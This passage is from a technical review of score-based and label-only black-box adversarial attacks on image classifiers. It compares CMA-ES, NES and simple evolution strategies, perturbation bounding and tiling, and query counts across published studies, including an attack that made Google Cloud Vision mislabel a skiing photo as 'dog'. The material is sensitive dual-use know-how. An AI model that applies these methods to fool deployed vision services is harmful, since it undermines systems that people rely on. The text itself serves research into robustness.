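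Rounded scores are also a problem because they create ties. If p_y is 0.9999 for one candidate and 0.9980 for another, a service that reports two decimals returns 1.00 for both. The sample code in Hansen's tutorial checks whether the best candidate ties with the one 70% of the way down the ranking. If so, the code multiplies σ by a little more than 1.22, which widens the search until the scores differ again.

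### Staying within the bound

An evolution strategy samples from an unbounded distribution, while an L∞ attack allows only values between −ε and ε. The attacker can redraw any candidate that breaks the bound without using queries, but this is impractical with many variables. If each of 3,072 variables independently has a 1% chance of exceeding the bound, only about one draw in 26 trillion stays inside it.

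Qiu and colleagues instead clip the perturbation, replacing any value above ε with ε and any value below −ε with −ε. Their CMA-ES first draws values with a standard deviation of 1. If those values are in the same units as the pixel values, clipping at ε = 0.05 changes 96% of them, so nearly every entry in the first perturbations is exactly +ε or −ε.

Clipping samples to the bound ε can distort CMA-ES updates. For example, if a variable has mean 0.04 and σ = 0.02, and ε is 0.05, draws of 0.06 and 0.08 both become 0.05. If the update uses the clipped values, each step counts as 0.01, or half of σ, although the actual steps were one and two times σ. The distribution then contracts for reasons unrelated to fitness. Hansen advises against using clipped values this way because it violates CMA-ES's assumptions about its samples, and warns that the step size may diverge or shrink too fast.

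Using the unclipped values in the update causes a different problem, because nothing keeps the mean near the bound. It can drift out to 0.30, where every nearby candidate has the same clipped value, and reversing that variable takes a step of at least 0.35. Hansen suggests evaluating the clipped candidate and adding a penalty to its fitness equal to α times the squared distance between the clipped and unclipped versions. Qiu and colleagues describe clipping without a penalty and do not specify whether their update uses the clipped or unclipped values.

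Meunier and colleagues avoid clipping at ε through a substitution they take from Carlini and Wagner. The search runs over unrestricted numbers τ, and the classifier receives

x + ε tanh(τ).

Tanh turns any real number into one between −1 and 1, so ε·tanh(τ) keeps the change to a pixel value between −ε and ε. With ε = 0.05, τ = 0.5 changes the value by 0.023, τ = 1 by 0.038, τ = 2 by 0.048 and τ = 3 by 0.0498. No finite τ gives exactly 0.05. The attacker still has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 so that the image can be displayed, which means a pixel at 0.98 can rise by only 0.02.

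This substitution usually puts the best τ at infinity. If the loss is nearly linear within the bound, a perturbation δ changes it by about Σ g_i δ_i, where g_i is the gradient for variable i. The largest change is ε Σ |g_i|, which requires δ_i = +ε wherever g_i is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. Every variable is then at its bound, which ε tanh(τ_i) reaches only as τ_i goes to plus or minus infinity. A variable whose best change lies inside the bound still has a finite optimal τ_i.

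A search whose optimum is at infinity benefits from steps that lengthen quickly. Meunier and colleagues start at σ = 1, where about 14% of the entries in a Gaussian sample come within 10% of the bound, compared with 88% at σ = 10. They argue that an optimum at infinity favours Cauchy sampling and the path-length rule of CMA-ES. Their (1+1)-ES doubles σ after each success.

They also tried searching only the corners of the allowed region, where every value is exactly +ε or −ε. Moon and colleagues had observed that attacks with access to the gradient mostly end up there. Since a sign cannot vary continuously, the evolution strategy varies the probability of each sign:

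P(δ_i = +ε) = exp(a_i) / (exp(a_i) + exp(b_i)).

For every query, the attack draws a fresh set of signs with these probabilities. Each probability depends only on the difference a_i − b_i. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 5 gives 99.3%. Meunier and colleagues use two variables per sign but report that one works about as well.

The optimum lies at infinity here too. The attacker maximises the expected loss over random sign patterns, which cannot exceed the loss of the best pattern. Ties aside, it reaches that loss only if every draw produces the best pattern, which requires probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 and therefore infinite differences. (This objective appears in the paper as a minimum, although the other formulas there maximise the same loss.) With finite differences, the draws remain random. If each of 7,500 signs is 99% certain, about 75 are still wrong in a typical draw,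 so the same a and b can receive a different fitness from one query to the next.

Corner search changes every pixel by the full ε, so every perturbation has the largest L2 norm that the bound allows. With separable CMA-ES, corner search reduced the median number of queries for untargeted attacks from 191 to 38, but the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 94.0% to 64.2%. Jumping quickly to the corners seems to work well on easy images, while reaching a specific wrong label often requires finer adjustment.

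### Describing the perturbation with fewer variables

Many search methods cannot start on a problem with 150,528 variables. Meunier and colleagues ruled out several methods in their software library, including NEWUOA and Bayesian optimisation, because their initial sampling stage grows in proportion to the number of variables. Full CMA-ES also has a storage limit, which *LM-CMA* puts at 10,000 variables.

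Tiling gives every pixel in a square block the same change. Meunier and colleagues credit the idea to Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, who observed in 2018 that gradient values at neighbouring pixels are correlated. Qiu and colleagues evolve a 32 by 32 colour picture, which has 3,072 values. They enlarge it by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies each value into a 7 by 7 block of the full image. Evolving the smaller picture shrinks the full covariance matrix from 91 GB to 38 MB. Blocks of 4 by 4 pixels would give 9,408 variables, just under the 10,000 limit.

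Meunier and colleagues report using 30 or 50 tiles. Neither is a square number, so they presumably mean tiles per side, which gives 2,700 or 7,500 variables across three color channels.

Tiling reduces the number of variables by a factor of 49 but rules out any pattern inside a block. How much this weakens the attack depends on the gradient. If all 49 gradient values in a block have the same sign, a single shared change raises the loss as much as the best pixel-by-pixel pattern would. If the values are random and independent, the shared change typically achieves only a seventh as much, because most of the values cancel in the sum.

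Enlarging the grid leaves the L∞ norm unchanged but multiplies the L2 norm by 7, because each value now appears 49 times. An attacker with an L2 bound of 5 must therefore keep the L2 norm of the small grid below about 0.71.

Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring grid values instead of copying them, so the changes vary smoothly between grid points. It also stays within the L∞ bound, because each pixel receives a weighted average of grid values. But a transition from +ε to −ε passes through zero, so part of the image changes by less than the bound permits. For a grid of independent random values of ±ε, the root mean square change is about two thirds of ε.

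Duwe and colleagues compared nearest-neighbour and bilinear enlargement in a label-only attack that minimises the L2 norm. Nearest-neighbour enlargement did better on all seven ImageNet networks. Their score, which adds up perturbation sizes over the course of the attack (lower is better), was 17% higher on average with bilinear enlargement. The result may not apply to attacks with a fixed L∞ bound, though the loss of amplitude would be a disadvantage of bilinear enlargement there too.

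Another way to reduce the number of variables is to build the perturbation from low-frequency waves. For each colour channel of a 224 by 224 image, the change at column u and row v is

δ(u, v) = Σ a_jk cos(πj(u + ½)/224) cos(πk(v + ½)/224), with j and k running from 0 to 31.

The variables are the 32 × 32 × 3 coefficients a_jk, again 3,072 of them. The highest-frequency wave goes from peak to trough in about 7 pixels, so the smallest detail is about the size of a tile. But each coefficient changes the whole image. Many small coefficients can add up to a change far above ε at a single pixel, so the attacker has to apply the bound after summing the waves. Clipping the sum creates sharp edges, which bring back some of the high frequencies the basis left out.

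The choice of coordinates can affect the search even when the set of possible perturbations stays the same. For example, an attacker could use a rotation of the original variables to describe a grid of tiles by the amplitudes of its component waves. Leaving aside how the attacker enforces the bound, full CMA-ES would search in the same way as before if it started with equal variance in every direction. Separable CMA-ES would search differently because it would adapt one variance per wave instead of one per tile. A large variance for a low-frequency wave makes neighbouring tiles brighten and darken together, and a diagonal covariance matrix over the tiles cannot represent that correlation.

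Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) still alter individual pixels, but only in part of the image. As Duwe and colleagues describe it, their Subspace Activation Evolution Strategy (SA-ES) smooths the image, converts the red channel to ones and zeros, and finds the largest patch of ones, which must be at least 8 by 8 pixels. The evolution strategy then alters this patch in all three colour channels. Because the choice of patch depends only on the image, it requires no queries, but the classifier may not rely much on that region.

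SA-ES removes about 43% of the variables, compared with 98% for 7 by 7 tiles:

| Description of the perturbation | Variables for a 224 by 224 colour image | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Every value separately | 150,528 | Nothing within the bound |
| 7 by 7 tiles | 3,072 | Differences within a tile |
| 32 by 32 grid, bilinear | 3,072 | Fine detail and abrupt edges |
| 32 by 32 lowest waves | 3,072 | Half-waves shorter than about 7 pixels |
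| SA-ES patch | About 86,000 | Any change outside the patch |

### Random tiled noise as an attack

Meunier and colleagues also tested an attack with no search. They divided the image into tiles, added +ε or −ε to each tile with equal probability, and submitted the result once. They describe the success rate at ε = 0.05 as quite high, and conclude that convolutional networks are not robust to tiled random noise. (Convolutional networks detect patterns by sliding small filters across the image.)

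They repeated the test on Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with different tile counts and ε values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. The most effective number of tiles was the same for all three networks and every ε. Inception-v3 takes 299 by 299 pixel images and the other two take 224 by 224, so the best tile is a third wider in pixels on Inception-v3. This suggests that the tile's size relative to the objects in the image matters more than its size in pixels.

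Inception-v3 resisted the noise better than the other two networks. Meunier and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that its parallel filters of different sizes weaken the effect, since a given tile size may disturb some filters less than others.

In Qiu and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50 with a grid of 32 by 32 tiles, the effect depended strongly on ε. The median number of queries was 335 at ε = 0.03, 21 at 0.05, 3 at 0.07 and 1 at 0.09. Their CMA-ES draws its first 25 candidates before it updates anything, so a median of 25 or fewer means that random patterns alone fooled at least half of the images. At ε = 0.09, the first random pattern fooled at least half of them.

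A plausible explanation is that neighbouring gradient values are correlated. If the 49 pixels of a block have separate random signs, their effects on the loss mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 7 times the effect of a single pixel. If the pixels share a sign and the gradient has the same sign and size throughout the block, the total is 49 times the effect of a single pixel. Over the whole image, a random tiled pattern then changes the loss about seven times as much as random pixel noise with the same ε. Blocks much larger than the region over which the gradient is similar bring no further gain, and may have less effect where the gradient has opposite signs in neighbouring regions.

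Meunier and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, and their result may not hold for vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compare them. Duwe and colleagues attacked a vision transformer with blocky perturbations in a full label-only attack. By their measure, it was about twice as hard to attack as ResNet-50. Another attack they compared, which follows the geometry of the decision boundary, did far better on the transformer than on ResNet-50. The difficulty depends on the search method as well as the network. Neither attack measures how often a single random pattern succeeds.

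Tiled noise changes how to interpret query counts. If a random pattern has a 2% chance of fooling the classifier on a given image, the chance that at least one pattern succeeds is 40% for 25 independent patterns and 87% for 100. An evolution strategy on a tiled grid gets these successes without learning anything. A comparison between two strategies therefore needs a baseline of repeated random tiled noise with the same grid and ε.

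### How much of the covariance matrix an attack can learn

With many variables, CMA-ES may use up its query budget before it has learned much about the covariance matrix C. The estimate below, which is in neither paper, applies Hansen's default learning rates to the settings of Qiu and colleagues: 3,072 variables, a population of 25 (slightly below Hansen's default of 28) and 400 generations, or 10,000 queries. Qiu and colleagues do not report their learning rates, so using the defaults is an assumption.

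With a population of 25, the 12 selected candidates have μ_eff = 7.28, and the default formulas give c₁ ≈ 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ and c_μ ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁶. New information therefore gets a total weight of 1.36 × 10⁻⁶ per generation, which adds up to about 0.054% after 400 generations, so C starts as the identity matrix and stays very close to it. Raising that weight to 63% would take about 740,000 generations, or 18 million queries.

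Implementations differ, but probably not enough to change this conclusion. The older formula in Ros and Hansen gives 0.051%. Hansen considers rates of about μ_eff/n² conservative for large n, and finds μ_eff/n^1.5 slightly too fast to be stable. Even the faster rate would replace only 1.7% of the matrix in 400 generations. The negative weights in the current default version remove about as much variance as the positive updates add, so they do not change the order of magnitude.

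The percentage describes the whole matrix, and a single direction can change more. When selection is random, the evolution path p_c has a squared length of about n, so one rank-one update can add about 0.065% to the variance along the path. If all 400 updates pointed the same way at that length, they would add 26% to the variance and make the axis 12% longer. Steady progress in one direction can make the path longer than that. But even the two-variable valley in the earlier example needed an axis ratio of 3.2.

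Separable CMA-ES learns much faster than full CMA-ES because it multiplies the learning rate by Ros and Hansen's factor of (n + 2)/3, which is 1,025 for 3,072 variables. At that rate, it replaces about 40% of each variance in 400 generations, which is enough to distinguish tiles that need large steps from tiles that need small ones.

Most successful attacks end long before generation 400. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, CMA-ES took a median of 21 queries, so half of the attacks ended within the first generation, before the algorithm had updated its mean, step size or covariance matrix C. In the targeted experiment, successful attacks took 4,142 queries on average, or about 166 generations. By then the new information in C had a weight of about 0.02%.

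The advantage that Qiu and colleagues found for CMA-ES therefore probably does not come from a learned covariance matrix. With C close to the identity, the algorithm samples almost equally in all directions, averages the better half of the candidates and adjusts one step size. Even the step size reacts slowly, because its evolution path averages over about 330 generations. The advantage may well come from averaging candidates, since CMA-ES combines the best 12 of 25, while the (1+1)-ES bases each move on one comparison. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that the population may explain the result, and call for further tests. Running the same algorithm with c₁ and c_μ set to zero would show how much the matrix contributes.

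The same arithmetic casts doubt on an explanation by Meunier and colleagues. In their targeted attacks, full CMA-ES succeeded on every image and separable CMA-ES on 94.0%, which they attribute to the full version's greater precision. But with 7,500 variables and default learning rates, full CMA-ES would have replaced only about 0.006% of its covariance matrix after 6,662 queries, the average it used, and 0.09% by the end of the 100,000-query budget, so it could hardly have learned which tiles belong together. The separable version adapts its 7,500 variances about 2,500 times faster, and may have done worse because it fitted some of them to noise.

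Full CMA-ES can replace 63% of its covariance matrix within 10,000 queries only if the search has no more than about 70 variables, and even a colour grid of 5 by 5 tiles has 75. A grid this coarse rules out most of the perturbations an attacker might want. This is one reason to search the input vector of an image generator instead, which is much shorter than the image's list of pixel values.

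## Attacks that use the classifier's confidence scores

A score-based attacker can estimate a gradient from the scores and follow it, or use the scores only to rank candidates. Ilyas and colleagues estimated gradients with NES in 2018, and several attacks that rank candidates with CMA-ES appeared in 2019.

### The NES attack

An attacker who has the model's weights often runs projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that helps the attack, clips the picture back to within ε of the original, and repeats. Ilyas and colleagues kept this procedure but estimated the gradient from queries. In their targeted attack on Inception-v3 with ε = 0.05, each step works as follows:

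1. Draw 25 random directions z and submit both x + σz and x − σz for each, with σ = 0.001. This takes 50 queries.
2. Combine the 50 probabilities of the target class into the paired NES estimate g.
3. Raise every pixel value by 0.01 where g is positive, lower it by 0.01 where g is negative, and clip the result to the bound.

They also used momentum, which mixes earlier estimates into the current one to average out some of the error. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

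An estimate from 25 pairs gives very little information about any single pixel. Inception-v3 takes images with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. If the gradient has about the same size everywhere, the estimate has the right sign for about 50.4% of these values. On a nearly linear loss, a step along those signs achieves about 0.8% of what a step with every sign right would achieve. But measuring the gradient one value at a time takes 536,406 queries, so the NES step still makes about 80 times as much progress per query.

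Ilyas and colleagues claim that their method needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than earlier gradient estimation. They did not run the two side by side, because the earlier attack measured perturbations by the L2 norm and used a fixed number of queries.

### The test on Google Cloud Vision

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned scores for at most ten labels per picture. They tried to make it label a picture of people skiing as "dog". The service did not list "dog" for this picture, so they had no score to raise.

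They therefore started from a photograph of a dog and gradually turned it into the skiing picture. The algorithm first clips the dog photograph so that every value lies within 0.5 of the corresponding value in the skiing picture. It then takes NES steps that raise the "dog" score while tightening this bound. If "dog" drops out of the returned labels, the algorithm tries a shorter step. If even a very short step fails, it loosens the bound slightly and tightens it more slowly from then on.

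This schedule itself takes many queries. In the ImageNet version of the attack, the bound shrinks by at most 0.001 per step, so going from 0.5 to 0.05 takes at least 450 steps, or 22,500 queries. That is nearly half the median of 49,624 queries that the attack needed on ImageNet when the classifier returned only the top class and its probability.

The final picture was within 0.1 of the skiing picture, and the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. "Snow" came third with 84%. The bound was twice as wide as in the ImageNet tests. A success rate can't be estimated from a single picture. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that this example took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries. If each step tightened the bound by 0.001, 170 steps could not have reduced it from 0.5 to 0.1, so the settings probably differed from those used on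 ImageNet.

The sampling width σ may have differed too. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, which are 0.0039 apart on the scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who uploads such files has to round to these levels, which would erase most changes made with σ = 0.001. An attacker testing a network on their own computer can submit unrounded numbers.

### Early CMA-ES attacks

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Attack On Neural Networks*, compared CMA-ES with PEPG (parameter-exploring policy gradients), the OpenAI evolution strategy and a simple genetic algorithm. PEPG and the OpenAI strategy estimate a gradient from random samples, much as NES does, while the genetic algorithm mutates and recombines candidates. The main test used LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 values. The attacks always targeted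 the class that the network rated second most likely, which is usually the easiest to reach.

The attacks had no bound ε and ran until they succeeded, so every attack counted as a success. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the size of the perturbations, for populations of 25 and 100:

| Algorithm | L2, population 25 | L2, population 100 | L∞, population 25 | L∞, population 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
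| Genetic algorithm | 1.95 | 1.79 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| PEPG | 2.12 | 1.77 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| OpenAI evolution strategy | 1.95 | 1.66 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| CMA-ES | 1.46 | 1.83 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

CMA-ES had the smallest L2 norm with a population of 25 and the largest with a population of 100. Luo and colleagues suggest that the additional selected candidates added noise to its updates. But the larger population did better on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, where they tested only CMA-ES. The L2 norm was 2.83 with a population of 100 and 3.43 with 25.

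These norms depend heavily on the initial width of the search distribution. The initial step size was 0.05, so a first random sample on MNIST has an L2 norm of about 0.05 × √784 = 1.40, close to the best CMA-ES result of 1.46. On CIFAR-10 the same calculation gives 2.77, close to the result of 2.83. Each attack stopped at its first success, so it had little chance to shrink the perturbation, and a narrower initial distribution might have produced smaller perturbations. Luo and colleagues don't report query counts, so their results don't show which algorithm needs the fewest queries.

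*A CMA-ES-based adversarial attack on black-box deep neural networks* (2019) used CMA-ES to attack ImageNet classifiers. The attack samples from an independent Gaussian, as in separable CMA-ES, and adds a method for avoiding queries that do not help find a direction. The paper reports a higher success rate than the best black-box attack of the time, with 30% fewer queries.

### CMA-ES against the leading attacks of 2019

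Meunier and colleagues combined evolution strategies with tiling and compared them with two strong attacks. The bandits attack estimates gradients and reuses information from earlier steps, while the parsimonious attack searches over patterns of +ε and −ε. In the untargeted test, the attacks ran against Inception-v3 on 10,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. The evolution strategies in the table used 50 tiles, presumably per side, and cross-entropy loss.

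| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures counted as 10,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CMA-ES | 99.2% | 630 | 705 | 259 |
| Separable CMA-ES | 98.7% | 623 | 745 | 191 |
| Parsimonious | 98.4% | 702 | 851 | 222 |
| Separable CMA-ES, corners only | 97.4% | 485 | 732 | 38 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 97.3% | 510 | 766 | 63 |
| Bandits | 95.1% | 995 | 1,436 | 249 |
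| Random search | 38.2% | 527 | 6,381 | 5 |

The fourth column assumes, as before, that the printed means leave out failures.

Full CMA-ES fooled the classifier on about 80 more pictures than the parsimonious attack, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It also had the lower mean, but the parsimonious attack had the lower median. The lead shrinks at the tighter bound of ε = 0.01, where CMA-ES succeeded on 80.4% of the pictures and the parsimonious attack on 80.3%.

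The random search baseline repeatedly tries tiled noise. Half of its successes came within five queries, but it never fooled the classifier on 62% of the images. The baseline may be somewhat weak because, if its samples have a standard deviation of 1 before the tanh substitution, the typical change is only about 63% of the bound ε, whereas noise made of +ε and −ε uses the full bound.

Some established search methods did poorly. Differential evolution, which builds candidates from the differences between members of a population, succeeded on 76.0% of the pictures. Powell's method, which like NEWUOA needs many queries for its initial phase, succeeded on 7.3%. The (1+1)-ES succeeded on 92.8% with Gaussian sampling and 97.3% with Cauchy sampling.

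In some untargeted tests, the Cauchy (1+1)-ES needs fewer queries than CMA-ES. When Meunier and colleagues used the probability margin as the loss, the (1+1)-ES averaged 463 queries and full CMA-ES averaged 548, with failed attacks counted at the full query budget, although CMA-ES succeeded on slightly more images. On VGG-16 with 30 tiles, both methods succeeded on practically every image, and the (1+1)-ES averaged 86 queries compared with 176 for CMA-ES.

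The targeted test is harder and shows the differences between the algorithms more clearly. It used 1,000 images, random target classes, the same network and bound, and a budget of 100,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, failures counted as 100,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CMA-ES | 100% | 6,662 | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Parsimonious | 100% | 7,184 | 7,184 | 5,116 |
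| Separable CMA-ES | 94.0% | 6,768 | 12,362 | 3,797 |
| Bandits | 92.5% | 25,341 | 30,940 | 18,053 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 83.2% | 9,789 | 24,944 | 6,049 |
| Separable CMA-ES, corners only | 64.2% | 8,957 | 41,550 | 4,619 |

Here full CMA-ES clearly beats the (1+1)-ES. It uses 522 fewer queries than the parsimonious attack, a 7% saving. If the query counts have a standard deviation about as large as their mean, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 300 queries, so this saving is weak evidence that CMA-ES is more efficient. The paper's abstract reports savings of 90 queries for untargeted attacks and 800 for targeted ones, but these tables give 72 and 522.

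Ilyas and colleagues had used NES to attack the same network with the same bound and random targets. Their attack needed a median of 11,550 queries, about 2.5 times the 4,692 for CMA-ES. The two attacks differ in search space as well as algorithm, because NES estimated a gradient over all 268,203 values and CMA-ES searched a grid of tiles. Meunier and colleagues did not run NES on the same tiles, so their results do not separate the effect of the tiles from that of the algorithm.

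### A network trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to a network's training data so that the network learns to label them correctly. Meunier and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10 and attacked it on 1,000 images, with ε = 0.03125 and a budget of 20,000 queries. The means cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Tiles per side | Success rate | Mean queries |
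|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious | – | 42.0% | 1,130 |
| Full CMA-ES | 20 | 40.2% | 1,676 |
| Full CMA-ES | 32 | 40.2% | 2,311 |
| PGD with the model's weights | – | 36.0% | 20 |
| Bandits | 32 | 34.8% | 1,993 |
| Separable CMA-ES | 32 | 34.7% | 1,379 |
| Cauchy (1+1)-ES | 32 | 31.7% | 1,865 |
| Full CMA-ES | 10 | 30.4% | 363 |

The parsimonious attack succeeded on 18 more images than CMA-ES, a difference that could be due to chance, but it used about a third fewer queries. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so with 32 tiles per side each tile is a single pixel. Reducing the grid to 10 tiles per side lowered CMA-ES's success rate by nearly ten percentage points.

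Meunier and colleagues describe PGD's 36% success rate as the state of the art for an attacker with the model's weights. Such an attacker can also run any black-box attack, so the higher success rates of the two black-box attacks suggest that 20 steps of PGD were not the strongest attack available. The network was probably less robust than the PGD result implies.

### Three evolution strategies on the same grid

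Qiu and colleagues compared the (1+1)-ES, NES and CMA-ES on a grid of 32 by 32 tiles with a budget of 10,000 queries. At ε = 0.05, CMA-ES had the highest success rate on all three networks. On Inception-v3 it reached 98.91%, compared with 86.94% for NES and 69.52% for the (1+1)-ES. They also varied ε on ResNet-50. In this table's means, each failed attack counts as 10,000 queries.

| ε | (1+1)-ES: success | (1+1)-ES: mean | NES: success | NES: mean | CMA-ES: success | CMA-ES: mean |
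|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.13% | 8,010 | 35.70% | 6,936 | 83.53% | 3,219 |
| 0.03 | 48.61% | 5,245 | 71.01% | 3,523 | 99.60% | 701 |
| 0.05 | 70.68% | 2,994 | 89.83% | 1,496 | 99.87% | 294 |
| 0.07 | 86.42% | 1,417 | 96.57% | 614 | 100% | 125 |
| 0.09 | 95.25% | 495 | 98.94% | 250 | 100% | 60 |

The choice of algorithm matters more when the bound on the perturbation is tighter. At ε = 0.01, CMA-ES fooled the classifier on more than twice as many images as NES.

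As in the VGG-16 example, failures account for most of the queries in many of these means. At ε = 0.05, they contribute 0.2932 × 10,000 = 2,932 of the (1+1)-ES's mean of 2,994 queries. The tenfold gap between 2,994 and 294 therefore reflects how often each algorithm fails much more than how fast it succeeds.

Qiu and colleagues suggest the (1+1)-ES for attackers with few computing resources, partly because its successful attacks take so few queries. The median query counts for all images, including those where the attack failed, give less support for this advice because they are close on ResNet-50, at 17 for the (1+1)-ES and 21 for CMA-ES.

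The gap is widest in their targeted attacks on ResNet-50, where CMA-ES succeeded on 77.09% of the images, the (1+1)-ES on 6.22% and NES on 4.24%. The table of targeted results does not give the ε used, so these rates are hard to compare with those from other papers.

### How much of the gap is due to CMA-ES

Qiu and colleagues conclude that, of the three algorithms they tested, CMA-ES is the best at searching for perturbations. But their results could also be due to the easy test images or to how they set up the other two algorithms.

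Success rates over all pictures understate the differences between the algorithms, because many pictures are easy to attack. On ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05, random tiled noise is enough to fool the classifier on about half the pictures. On the other half, the (1+1)-ES succeeded for 41% of pictures, NES for 80% and CMA-ES for 99.7%.

The settings are a more serious problem, especially for NES, which ran with a population of 1 and a step size of 1. If this means one sample per update, nothing cancels the constant part of the fitness. Because cross-entropy is always positive, each update then moves towards the latest random sample whether or not that sample helped, and moves further when the loss is high. The NES attack of 2018 used 25 pairs of samples per update and a σ a thousand times smaller. It needed a median of 11,550 queries for targeted attacks on Inception-v3, so somewhat fewer than half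 succeeded within 10,000 queries. The version with a population of 1 succeeded on 4.24% of its pictures.

The (1+1)-ES can be checked more directly because Meunier and colleagues attacked the same three architectures with the same bound and budget. Their grid of 30 tiles is close to the 32 by 32 grid, but their VGG-16 includes batch normalisation, an extra processing step between layers.

| Network | CMA-ES, Qiu and colleagues | CMA-ES, Meunier and colleagues | (1+1)-ES, Qiu and colleagues | Cauchy (1+1)-ES, Meunier and colleagues |
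|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 98.91% | 98.9% | 69.52% | 95.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.87% | 99.9% | 70.68% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 99.9% | 80.24% | 100% |

The two groups' CMA-ES results agree almost exactly, although one group clipped its perturbations and the other used the tanh substitution. Their (1+1)-ES results differ by 20 to 29 percentage points. Cauchy sampling explains only part of this gap, since Meunier and colleagues' Gaussian version still reached 87.6% on Inception-v3. CMA-ES seems to tolerate different set-ups well, which is an advantage. But much of its lead over the (1+1)-ES in Qiu and colleagues' tests probably comes from a set-up that suited the (1+1)-ES badly.

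This (1+1)-ES seems to have gotten stuck, judging by its query counts. Its successful attacks on ResNet-50 averaged 88.5 queries, so at most 9% of them took 1,000 or more. The last 9,000 queries of the budget therefore produced successful attacks on at most 6% of all pictures, and the attack failed on 29%.

Clipping could be the cause. If the starting values are in pixel units, about 96% of them lie beyond the bound, and their typical size is 0.67, more than 13 times the bound. If the algorithm stores the unclipped values, changing a tile from +ε to −ε takes a step of about that size. The one-fifth rule shortens the steps quickly after a run of failures, and most tiles can then no longer change sign. CMA-ES adapts its step size much more slowly in a search with 3,072 variables, so tiles keep changing sign in its samples.

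With such a wide initial distribution, clipped CMA-ES is close to a search over patterns of signs. The probability that a tile with mean m_i is set to +ε is about Φ(m_i/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For m_i = 0.5 and σ = 1, this probability is 69%. The corner search of Meunier and colleagues also adjusts the probability of each sign, using a slightly different formula. Qiu and colleagues therefore mainly tested how well the algorithms choose signs, and hardly tested how well they adjust the size of a change.

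The targeted results are the paper's strongest evidence for CMA-ES, since its median of 4,876 queries is too high to be explained by lucky first samples. But the set-up matters here too. The Cauchy (1+1)-ES of Meunier and colleagues succeeded on 83.2% of its pictures, and half of those successes, or about 42% of all the pictures, came within 6,049 queries. The (1+1)-ES of Qiu and colleagues succeeded on 6.22% within 10,000 queries. The networks differ and the bounds may too, but a sevenfold gap between two versions of the same algorithm is too large to ignore when comparing that algorithm with CMA-ES.

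### Newer tests

Few studies isolate the optimiser's effect on score-based attacks. Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, call this effect under-explored, although they point to an existing benchmark of black-box attacks.

Qiu and colleagues suspected that CMA-ES did well because it uses a population. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) shows that a population does not guarantee an advantage over a single candidate, even when the perturbations are similar. Consensus-based optimisation moves a population of points towards a weighted average in which better points count more. On ImageNet, this method improved greatly once it could build its perturbations from squares, as the Square Attack does. It still did not match the Square Attack,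 which keeps a single candidate and replaces it when a random change helps.

Kfir, Sarafian and colleagues (2025), in *EvoGrad*, applied CMA-ES to attacks with more than 30,000 variables, which described the position and contents of fixed-size boxes in the picture. The objective rewarded both a wrong label and a small mean squared change, so the search had to keep shrinking the perturbation after the label had changed. Their own method trains a small neural network to predict the gradient from points already queried, and uses the Gaussian from CMA-ES to give more weight to promising regions. An extended version, EvoGrad², also corrects for curvature.

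| Method | Classifier's accuracy after the attack | Mean squared change | Time to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 2% | 0.05 | 20 minutes |
| EvoGrad | 2% | 0.001 | 6 hours |
| EvoGrad² | 2% | 0.001 | 7 hours |
| CMA-ES, then EvoGrad | 2% | 0.001 | 3 hours |

Kfir and colleagues report that CMA-ES alone did not converge to a satisfactory adversarial example. It fooled the classifier as often as the other methods did, but with a typical change of 0.22 per pixel value, compared with 0.03 for EvoGrad. This result is compatible with the earlier successes of CMA-ES. The attacks of Meunier and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues limited the size of the change in advance and stopped at the first wrong label, so CMA-ES did not need to refine a perturbation that already worked.

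The search also had 30,000 variables instead of 3,072. With the same population, this makes full CMA-ES learn its covariance matrix nearly a hundred times more slowly. Kfir and colleagues give running times for the attacks but no query counts, so it is unclear how the methods would compare with equal query budgets.

Kfir and colleagues compared the methods by number of evaluations in their tests on synthetic functions. CMA-ES improved faster at first and then levelled off, and EvoGrad overtook it after about 8,000 evaluations. If the same held for images, CMA-ES would be ahead for most of a 10,000-query attack. To use this fast start in their image attacks, they ran CMA-ES first and passed its result to EvoGrad. This halved EvoGrad's running time without increasing the distortion.

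## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Far from the decision boundary, all the candidates in a generation get the same label, so a label-only attacker cannot use the labels to rank them. Label-only evolution strategies therefore first find a misclassified image, however distorted, and then bring it closer to the original while keeping it misclassified.

### Ranking by distance

The usual fitness, which the attack minimises, is

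F(x) = ‖x − x₀‖₂ + P(x),

where x₀ is the original image. The penalty P(x) is 0 if the label is wrong and a very large constant if it is still correct. The attacker can compute the distance without the classifier, so queries are needed only for the penalty.

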